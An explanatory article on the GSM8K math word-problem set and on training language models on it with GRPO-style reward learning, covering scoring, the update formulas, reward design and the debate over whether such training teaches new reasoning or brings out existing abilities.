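# GSM8K as a training set for reasoning by reinforcement learning, and what the training does to a model's other behaviour

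## The GSM8K problems and what a score on them records

GSM8K ("Grade School Math 8K") is a public collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems in English, each with a written solution and a numerical answer. OpenAI released it in 2021 as a test for language models. Researchers now also train models on it, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a program checks the final number in each, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the answers that passed.

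Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to reason or mostly brings out what the model could already do. They also disagree about whether a model trained this way still refuses harmful requests as reliably as before. Both disputes depend on details of the problems and the scoring.

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The models discussed here have from about a hundred million to hundreds of billions of parameters. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text to produce a base model, which can continue text but has not been specifically trained to follow requests. An instruction-tuned model has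 been trained to follow requests, and usually to refuse harmful ones. A common method for this later training is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce solutions written by people or by another model.

### A problem worked through

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, gave this example. Beth bakes four batches of cookies in a week, with two dozen cookies in each batch, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? The written solution has three steps, with these calculations:

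```
4*2 = <<4*2=8>>8 dozen cookies
12*8 = <<12*8=96>>96 cookies
96/16 = <<96/16=6>>6 cookies
```

The final answer is 6, and that single integer is all that an automatic check needs.

The double angle brackets are calculator marks. The researchers added them to the finished solutions, using fixed rules and a fine-tuned model, because the language models of the time often made arithmetic mistakes. In training, the marks are treated as ordinary text. In a test, once the model has written a well-formed expression and an equals sign inside the brackets, a calculator program works out the result and inserts it in place of the model's own next tokens. The 2021 scores therefore reflect the calculator's help with arithmetic.

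### How OpenAI built the set

Freelancers found through Upwork wrote the first thousand problems and solutions. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then organised the collection of the rest. The researchers gave the writers draft questions generated by GPT-3, which the writers could use unchanged, rework or ignore. Some of the questions may therefore have begun as machine text, although the problems are usually described as human-written.

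The problems take two to eight steps to solve and rely mainly on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. None needs a concept beyond early algebra, and most don't require defining a variable. Cobbe and colleagues expected a bright middle-school pupil to be able to solve every one.

OpenAI's researchers cared more about variety than difficulty when they built GSM8K. Some earlier collections, such as AQuA-RAT with its 100,000 problems, were much larger but drew heavily on shared templates. When test problems share templates with training problems, a model can score well by recognising the template. The researchers told the problem writers not to reuse settings or patterns, computed how similar each pair of problems was, and sent the writers feedback based on the results. They also asked for solutions in ordinary language with as much explanation as possible, whereas some older sets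 gave only equations or final answers.

Workers re-solved every problem, but never one they had written, and the researchers repaired or discarded the problems on which the answers disagreed. In a further round on a smaller sample, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems, which the researchers took as their estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities. *KisMATH* (2025) reports a similar rate, with 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 test problems. One of the three examples printed in the original paper has a wrong answer. Tina has 36 cans of soda; three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 in total, which leaves 14, but the printed solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk and gives 11.

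The finished set has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. A test score is informative only if the model has not trained on the test problems, which is hard to guarantee when the problems are public.

### What a correct answer draws on

The problem about Beth's cookies requires several abilities. The solver has to read the clumsy phrase "4, 2 dozen batches" as four batches of two dozen, and has to know that a dozen is twelve, which the problem does not state. The solver then has to choose the steps, put them in a workable order and do the arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues thought the main difficulty was interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps.

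In one sample solution from the GSM8K paper, the arithmetic is right but the plan is wrong. The problem is to find how much food a kennel's dogs need in a week, given that three German Shepherds eat 5 kilograms a day each and two bulldogs eat 3 kilograms each. The answer is 147 kilograms. A fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7, added the results and answered 56, leaving out the number of dogs.

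The balance between logical and non-logical errors depends on the numbers in the problem. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that altered the numbers in GSM8K problems. As the numerical ranges widened, non-logical errors increased, and most of these were arithmetic slips. GSM8K is therefore manageable partly because most of its numbers are easy to calculate with.

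GSM8K has no proofs or advanced mathematics, and its questions seldom contain information that the solver should ignore. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, called the questions too clean to test robustness for this reason. The usual way of marking ignores the reasoning. A GSM8K score also does not measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so safety studies have to measure that separately.

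### Scoring one attempt or many

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) gives a recent example of that marking. The model writes one solution to each problem, a program extracts the last number by pattern matching, and the answer counts as correct only if that number exactly matches the key. Because nothing else is checked, a muddled solution that ends on the right integer gets full credit, while a sensible one with a slip at the end gets none.

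The share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt is its pass@1. Evaluators may also allow k attempts and count a problem as solved if at least one of them is right, which gives pass@k. Suppose that a model has probability p of solving a particular problem on each independent attempt. On average that problem contributes p to pass@1 and

1 − (1 − p)^k

to pass@k. A problem that the model solves one time in fifty (p = 0.02) adds almost nothing to pass@1, but contributes about 0.87 to pass@100.

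The gap between the two scores can be large. Liu and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 68.2% of the test problems in one attempt, while an earlier, weaker version solved 94% at least once in 32 attempts. Pass@k is closer to a measure of which problems the model is able to solve, though it also counts correct answers reached by luck. A user of the model wouldn't see that success rate, because somebody still has to pick out the right attempt.

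### The 2021 experiments

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the written solutions, then took one answer from each model to each test problem. The model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems. When they trained the same model to give the final answer without any steps before it, it solved 5.2%.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its final answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so a model that has already written "96 cookies" only has to divide to get 6, while a model that must answer at once has to get from the question to 6 without any written intermediate result. The experiment roughly measures how much this helps on these problems, but only for one fairly small model from 2021.

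Larger models did better, but the researchers doubted that size alone would be enough. Using what they called a naive extrapolation, they estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. By 2023, however, Liu and colleagues had reached 81.5% with two models of 1.3 billion parameters each, one to generate solutions and the other to choose among them. They did this with better data, training the first model on 12.3 million synthetic problems with Python solutions, all produced by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

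The idea of a second model that chooses came from the 2021 paper, where its name is a verifier. Training it took three stages:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the training problems for two epochs (complete passes through the data).
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each solution correct or incorrect according to its final answer.
3. Train a separate model on these labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

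At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. The answer key was enough to label about 750,000 solutions to the roughly 7,500 training problems, so nobody had to grade the reasoning in them.

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning but are still labelled correct, so the verifier is trained on them as correct examples. A large generator paired with a small verifier did much better than a small generator paired with a large verifier, so they suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. Results improved as the number of candidate solutions rose to 400 and then began to decline, apparently because a wider search turned up more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

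With the full training set, the six-billion-parameter model and its verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger, but the smaller system had to write 100 solutions per problem, compared with one for the larger model. When the training set was small, the verifier did not help.

The researchers deliberately kept the generator's training short. When they continued fine-tuning for 100 epochs, the share of problems solved in one attempt kept rising more or less steadily, but the share solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Repeatedly training on the same solutions had made the model overconfident, and its attempts covered fewer of the possible approaches. A model can therefore become more accurate on a single attempt while ceasing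 to solve problems that it used to solve occasionally. This experiment trained the model to imitate solutions, so it does not establish whether training with rewards has the same effect.

### A finished test that still works as training data

Current models have little left to gain on GSM8K. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, gave all 1,319 test problems to 16 leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collected five answers to each problem from each model. The average score was 94.85%, and every model scored between 93.9% and 95.6%. Stronger models have appeared since, but some of the remaining errors come from defects in the problems. In a separate run, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the same 28 problems (2.12%), which Cheng and colleagues treat as a rough indication of how many have defective wording or answers.

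Differences of about a point between scores near 95% mean very little, because with 1,319 problems the standard error of a score is about 0.6 percentage points. The five best models in the panel lie within 0.3 points of one another. The method of answering can matter more than the model. In 2023 Liu and colleagues already measured 97.0% for GPT-4 when it answered in program code. The same 16 models differ much more on harder problems, with scores from 48.7% to 94.0% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

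Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score observed. GSM8K meets that definition on the figures above. They add that saturation can be good news, because it may mean that models have mastered the task. But it does not show that models are perfectly reliable on it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that almost every leading model of the time still made simple mistakes on almost every test in its collection, even after the researchers had removed faulty questions.

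A problem set can be useful for training a model even if it can't separate the best models from one another. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts at a problem, so it needs problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. GSM8K contains such problems for many small or older models. The seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, solved 14.6% of GSM8K problems in one attempt each, and the 70-billion-parameter version solved 56.8%.

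The small size of the training set is also less of a handicap when a model learns from its own attempts than when it imitates given solutions. Liu and colleagues considered 7,473 problems too few for fine-tuning a language model on the problems' solutions, but enough for training a good verifier. Imitation provides one solution per problem to copy, whereas a model that writes its own can produce a hundred different attempts at each problem, and a program can check them all against one integer with very little computation.

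## How a model is trained on GSM8K by reward

Reward training on GSM8K repeats one short cycle hundreds or thousands of times. For the problem about Beth's cookies, whose answer is 6, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The software draws the problem from the training set and gives it to the model, usually with an instruction to reason first and finish with a single number.
2. The model writes a group of solutions, often eight. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
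3. A program extracts the final number from each solution.
4. A solution that ends in 6 earns a reward of 1, and any other solution earns 0.
5. The software compares each reward with the group's average. The result is the solution's advantage, which is positive if the solution did better than average and negative if it did worse.
6. The software changes the parameters slightly. The tokens in solutions with positive advantages become more likely, and those in solutions with negative advantages become less likely.
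7. The changed model attempts the next problem.

Real runs process a batch of problems at once. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, because the reward comes from a fixed check rather than a person's judgement. The cycle uses only the final number from GSM8K's written solutions, so the model never copies a human's working. In the basic method, every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any false step in a solution that reaches the right answer. This is one reason some researchers reward individual steps instead.

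### Advantages within a group

The most common way to calculate advantages comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It introduced an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO ("policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model in training). For a solution with reward r, the advantage is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

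Suppose that two of eight solutions to the cookie problem give the correct answer, 6. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training reinforces a correct solution more strongly when fewer of the eight are correct. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65 and the seven others get −0.38 each.

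If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) treats this as a basic flaw of the method and proposes comparing each reward with a fixed threshold instead of the group's mean. With a threshold of one half, for example, eight wrong solutions would each get an advantage of −0.5, and training would make all of them less likely.

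The chance of a useful group depends on how often the model solves the problem. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, a group of eight contains both right and wrong solutions with probability

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

This is about 15% for a problem the model solves 2% of the time, 99% for one it solves half the time, and 34% for one it solves 95% of the time.

Using a model's overall score as p gives only an upper limit on the share of mixed groups, because problems differ in difficulty and that variation can only lower the share. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% but produces no mixed groups, so it would learn nothing. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scores 14.6%, the limit is about 72%. For a leading model that scores 95%, the limit is 34%, and the real share is probably much lower, because some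 of the remaining failures are on defective problems that the model misses every time. GSM8K therefore suits small or older models better than the strongest ones, though a very weak model would rarely find a correct solution to learn from.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated the share of wasted groups for Big-Math, a larger collection with recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems. With eight answers per group, 44% of groups would be wasted because their answers would be all correct or all incorrect.

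They also proved that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the strength of GRPO's push on a problem is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.50 if four are right, 0.43 if two are and 0.33 if one is. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division in the formula for A. The strength of its push depends on the square of the standard deviation (0.25, 0.19 and 0.11), so it gives relatively less weight to very hard and very easy problems. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division but discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more problems to replace them.

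Larger groups help most on hard problems. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of 11 solutions gives 95% of the push of an unlimited group on a problem the model solves half the time, but that it takes 69 solutions to reach 95% on a problem the model solves one time in twenty.

### Limits on how far the model moves

GRPO has two devices that restrain the updates. Let ρ be a token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the solution. For each token, the training tries to increase

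min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

and averages this quantity over the tokens of each solution and then over the group. The clip function replaces ρ with the nearest limit when it falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.50 in a good solution brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.60. In a bad solution, the incentive to reduce it ends at 0.40.

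Clipping matters when the software makes several updates from the same batch of solutions. At the first update, the model is still the one that wrote the solutions, so ρ is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* describes training with only one update per batch. *Recent reasoning research*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, describes clipping as a safeguard for repeated updates and notes that this safeguard may not always be necessary.

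The second device is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the model with a fixed reference copy, normally the model as it was before the reward training. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as

q − log q − 1

where q is the token's probability under the reference copy divided by its present probability. The estimate is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. Doubling a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.50 costs 0.19β, and halving it from 0.50 to 0.25 costs 0.31β.

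The penalty is there because the reward checks only the final number and does nothing to preserve the model's other abilities. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) varied β in training on GSM8K in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. With a smaller β, the model moved further from its starting point, and its average score over a broad set of tests usually fell. In their later runs on a mixture of tasks, some eight-billion-parameter models reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests, so the team released one that scored 87.6%.

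Many recent recipes nevertheless omit the KL penalty. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both train on mathematics by reward and leave it out to encourage the model to explore. Readers therefore have to check each study for whether it uses the penalty and how large β is.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Some algebra gives the result that reward training with a KL penalty would reach if it ran to perfection. Take one problem, and let π0(y) be the probability that the starting model writes solution y. The aim is to find new probabilities π that maximise

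(average reward under π) − β × KL(π, π0)

where KL(π, π0) is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over solutions drawn from π. Now define a candidate answer,

π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. When this expression replaces the reward in the first formula, the quantity to maximise becomes

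β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the starting policy with each solution's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies the probability of every correct solution by e^(1/β) before the rescaling and leaves the wrong ones alone. A solve rate of p becomes

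p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

For a solve rate of 20% and β = 1, this is 0.544/(0.544 + 0.8), or about 40%. For β = 0.1, it is 99.98%. Published runs often set β well below 0.1, so the penalty alone would rarely stop a model from reaching near-perfect scores on problems it sometimes solves, though real runs stop long before they reach this optimum. The β in GRPO is not exactly comparable, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

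The formula multiplies the probability of every correct solution to a problem by the same factor. If a sound solution was three times as likely as one that reached the right number by luck, it is still three times as likely afterwards. A solution with zero probability would stay at zero, but a language model gives every possible text some probability. The practical limit is sampling, because a solution that never appears in any group is never rewarded.

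The derivation treats each problem separately and assumes that training can set the probability of each solution freely. A real model uses the same parameters for all problems, so training on one problem changes its solutions to others, including problems it has never solved, in ways the formula does not predict.

### Reading the answer and rewarding the format

The checking program must extract the answer from the model's response before comparing it with the key. Lambert and colleagues put eight worked examples in front of each GSM8K problem, to encourage the model to reason in steps, and took the last number in its response as the answer. Other recipes prompt the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Because small models often omit the tags, many recipes give a separate format reward for using them.

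The way the reward is scored can change what the model learns. *GRPO Demo*, a tutorial for Google's training library Tunix, trains the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on GSM8K with four reward functions. In the published code, a correct answer in perfect format gets 10 points. A badly wrong answer in perfect format gets 4.5, while a correct answer without any tags gets −2.5 because the program can't find it. This scoring strongly favours learning the format first. The tutorial's accuracy test also counts a response without the answer tag as wrong, so the measured score can rise even if the model gets no better at arithmetic.

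The same code gives half a point for an answer within 10% of the right one, even though each problem has one exact answer. It also misreads thousands separators. If the correct answer is 1000 and the model writes 1,000, one function fails to convert the text into a number and deducts half a point, and another reads the answer as 1.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even a small format reward can count for a lot in some groups. Suppose the format reward is only 0.1, all eight solutions are wrong, and two of them use the right format. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same as if the two had solved the problem. Tunix samples only two solutions per problem, so any difference in reward, however small, gives advantages of +1 and −1.

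Researchers disagree about how elaborate the reward should be. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration. In a personal blog post, *Binary Beats Tiered*, Tripathy reports that a right-or-wrong reward beat a graded one when training a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, though this was a single small project.

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model, Kimi K2, write 50 additional reward functions, and tried each in a short GRPO run on GSM8K with the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The best combination reached 66.0% accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.795, compared with 0.609 for three basic rewards alone. When they added five reward functions chosen at random, F1 fell to 0.047,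 which shows that badly chosen extra rewards can ruin a run. That result is more useful than the 66.0% accuracy, which is probably somewhat too high because the researchers used the GSM8K test set to choose among the rewards.

### How the method developed

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues used the answer key to label a model's own solutions, but they trained a separate verifier on the labels. STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, trained the model itself. The model writes solutions and then learns to imitate the ones that reach the correct answer. STaR does not train on the wrong solutions, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of methods like STaR.

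The clipping in GRPO comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. PPO became the usual choice for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. PPO also needs a value model to estimate the expected reward from a partly written response. The value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory. GRPO replaces the value model's estimate with the average reward of the group.

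*DeepSeekMath*, which reported the first GRPO experiments, used rewards from a learned model rather than a verifiable reward. The training used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and to MATH, a set of harder competition problems, with 64 sampled solutions per question and β = 0.04. The seven-billion-parameter model had already been trained on worked solutions. The reward training raised its GSM8K score from 82.9% to 88.2% and its MATH score from 46.8% to 51.7%.

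Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR later in 2024 and used PPO. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong answer earned none. They found that adding a learned reward model's scores to this reward gave worse results than using this reward alone. Their final runs combined the GSM8K training set with 7,500 problems from MATH and 14,973 prompts that tested whether the model followed precise instructions. The eight-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve.

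RLVR specifies where the reward comes from, while GRPO is the algorithm that turns rewards into updates. Wolfe notes in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that the two are usually used together, but any reinforcement-learning algorithm can work with either kind of reward. DeepSeek combined them in DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, using simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. The model began to write much longer reasoning during training, and the combination became a standard way to train reasoning models.

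GSM8K has since become the usual first exercise in the method. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 04* uses it to teach a GRPO-style loop, and the training library verl has a GSM8K example too. It is also the only reinforcement-learning data in nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source project for building a chatbot from scratch, according to *Chapter 28* of Silberstein's walk-through of the code. The problems are short and the runs need little compute. Ahmadi and colleagues searched through 50 reward functions in about 40 hours on one consumer graphics card.

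### Settings and scores in recent runs

Recent small-scale recipes differ considerably, even when they all use GRPO on GSM8K alone. The table compares Tunix with two studies from 2026, *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues) and *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya).

| Setting | Tunix | Carrino and colleagues | Chawla and colleagues |
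|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | about 3,360 | 1,800 | 800 |
| Solutions per problem | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| β | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 0.000003 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Longest solution, in tokens | 768 | 512 | 512 |
| Most points for the answer | 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Most points for everything else | 5.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 |

All three recipes use LoRA, a technique that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. (Other researchers have gone as low as 13 trained parameters.)

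The two studies started from the same model, Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, but got very different results. Carrino and colleagues raised its GSM8K score from 61.1% to 71.0%. Chawla and colleagues measured 65.2% before training and 66.0% after standard GRPO. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 84.6% before and after.

Chawla and colleagues present their gains as larger than this. They subtracted 1.5 percentage points from both starting scores to allow for the model's sensitivity to prompt wording, but did not adjust the post-training scores. They also tested on only 500 problems, which leaves a margin of error of about four points for the smaller model. Their modified version of GRPO brought that model to 68.6%, which is still within the margin.

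Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Chawla and colleagues used fewer problems, smaller groups, a lower learning rate and a β eight times as large, and nearly half of their possible points did not depend on the answer. One point went to solutions with more than four calculation steps, although some GSM8K problems need only two. Their model also stayed very close to its starting point, with an average KL divergence of about 0.005 per token. Because the run was so short and restrained, its small gain is weak evidence about what reward training on GSM8K can achieve.

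### GRPO compared with simpler methods

Carrino and colleagues also tested how much of GRPO's machinery is necessary. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on GSM8K in six ways:

- **GRPO**, with clipping and a KL penalty.
- **RGRA**, their own simplification, which keeps the group-based advantages and the KL penalty but drops the ratio ρ and the clipping.
- **Positive-only GRPO**, which sets all negative advantages to zero.
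- **REINFORCE**, the oldest and simplest of these algorithms, here with the raw rewards in place of advantages.
- **RAFT**, in which the model imitates the best-scoring solution from each group.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** on given solutions.

These are the scores on the GSM8K test problems, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 | 61.1 | 37.9 |
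| GRPO | 50.9 | 71.0 | 43.0 |
| RGRA | 53.1 | 72.7 | 43.3 |
| Positive-only GRPO | 35.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 |
| REINFORCE | 44.7 | 63.6 | 41.1 |
| RAFT | 14.1 | 67.0 | 41.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.5 | 63.8 | 33.8 |

GRPO and RGRA improved all three models and outperformed every other method on each. Training the models to imitate given solutions did much worse and lowered the scores of two that had already had extensive instruction tuning.

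RGRA's lead over GRPO is too small to show that RGRA is better. The differences on GSM8K range from 0.3 to 2.2 points, and each score has a standard error of more than a point. Across the study's nine tests, RGRA won 17 of 27 comparisons with GRPO. A fair coin would give at least 17 heads in 27 throws about one time in eight. The results still suggest that a model can learn GSM8K without clipping, which fits the earlier point that clipping has no effect when the software makes one update per batch. The study's list of settings does not give the number of updates per batch, so it is hard to tell how much clipping took place in the GRPO runs.

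Carrino and colleagues also conclude that negative feedback is indispensable, but their results support this only for the smallest model. Under RAFT and positive-only GRPO, that model's responses shrank to almost nothing within the first 20 steps, and it ended up worse than it began. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about the same with positive feedback only (70.6%) as with both kinds (71.0%). The researchers write that REINFORCE with raw rewards "collapses even in the larger 1.5B model", but their table shows that model improving by 2.5 points. Negative feedback does seem to make training more stable, especially for very small models.

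Nanochat simplifies GRPO further than RGRA does. According to Mintlify's *Reinforcement learning*, a documentation page for the project, nanochat uses no KL penalty or clipping, and its advantage is just the reward minus the group's mean. Pankaj Mathur's model card *nanochat-d34-rl* reports one run of this method on a model with 2.2 billion parameters. The model's GSM8K score rose from 13.3% to 23.1%, and its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 72.1% to 71.3%.

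## Two views of what the training changes in a model

Nanochat's run raised a model's GSM8K score by about ten points, but a higher score does not show what changed in the model. Some researchers think that rewarding correct answers teaches the model sound reasoning, which it can apply to problems outside the training set. Others think that the model could already produce the correct answers occasionally, and that the reward makes them more frequent.

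### The case that reward teaches reasoning

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used two tasks to test whether a trained model could cope with a change of rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

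The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 11 billion parameters, on example solutions, then continued with either reward training (using PPO) or more imitation, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the unseen rules.

| Task | Before | After reward training | After more imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
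| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that reward training learns rules that carry over, while imitation memorises the training data. Their results support the claim about imitation more strongly, because imitation did great damage, while reward training improved the card scores by only about three points.

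The set-up also differs from GSM8K training in that a checking program commented on each attempt and the model could try again. Reward training improved the text card score under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, and by 0.5 points with one round, which is closest to the usual GSM8K recipe. Reward training failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial imitation training, because the checker could not score the model's rambling responses. They did not measure how often the starting model solved these problems in many attempts, so the experiment can't show whether training created a new ability or made the model use an existing one more often.

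Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make a different argument for the same view. The reward checks only the answer, but sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so on average the reward favours it. Let c be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, a the probability that a sound one ends in the right answer, and b the same probability for an unsound one. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are

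sound reasoning: (1 − c)(a − b) / σ

unsound reasoning: −c(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever a is larger than b, the first is positive and the second negative. Suppose that 30% of solutions are sound, that sound ones succeed 90% of the time, and that unsound ones succeed 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.41 and σ is 0.49, so sound solutions get +1.00 on average and unsound ones −0.43.

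The proof assumes that groups are large and that a exceeds b. Wen and colleagues accept that the second assumption can fail when a model has picked up a bad habit that happens to give right answers. The proof covers only the training problems, so they needed an experiment to find out whether the effect extends to other problems.

Wen and colleagues defined a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K solutions has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. An eight-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged each solution's reasoning several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with integer answers. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. On the stricter score, the trained model stayed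 clearly ahead on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so contamination can't explain the 2025 result. The advantage was much less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. They did not test GSM8K.

### The case that reward brings out existing answers

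The best-known evidence for the second view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained several of the paper's models on GSM8K and MATH together, using GRPO and rewarding only correct answers. These were Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

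Yue and colleagues sampled up to 128 solutions per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts (k) grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then scored higher. They report this pattern on every test, though for GSM8K they give only curves, not numbers. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

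The researchers conclude that the trained model's reasoning stays within the range of the base model's. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

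In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The scores, given as percentages, show how the change develops.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, MATH-500 | pass@256, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
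| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points. On MATH-500, both scores had risen after 150 steps, and pass@256 fell below its starting value only later. The loss of coverage in this run was small and gradual.

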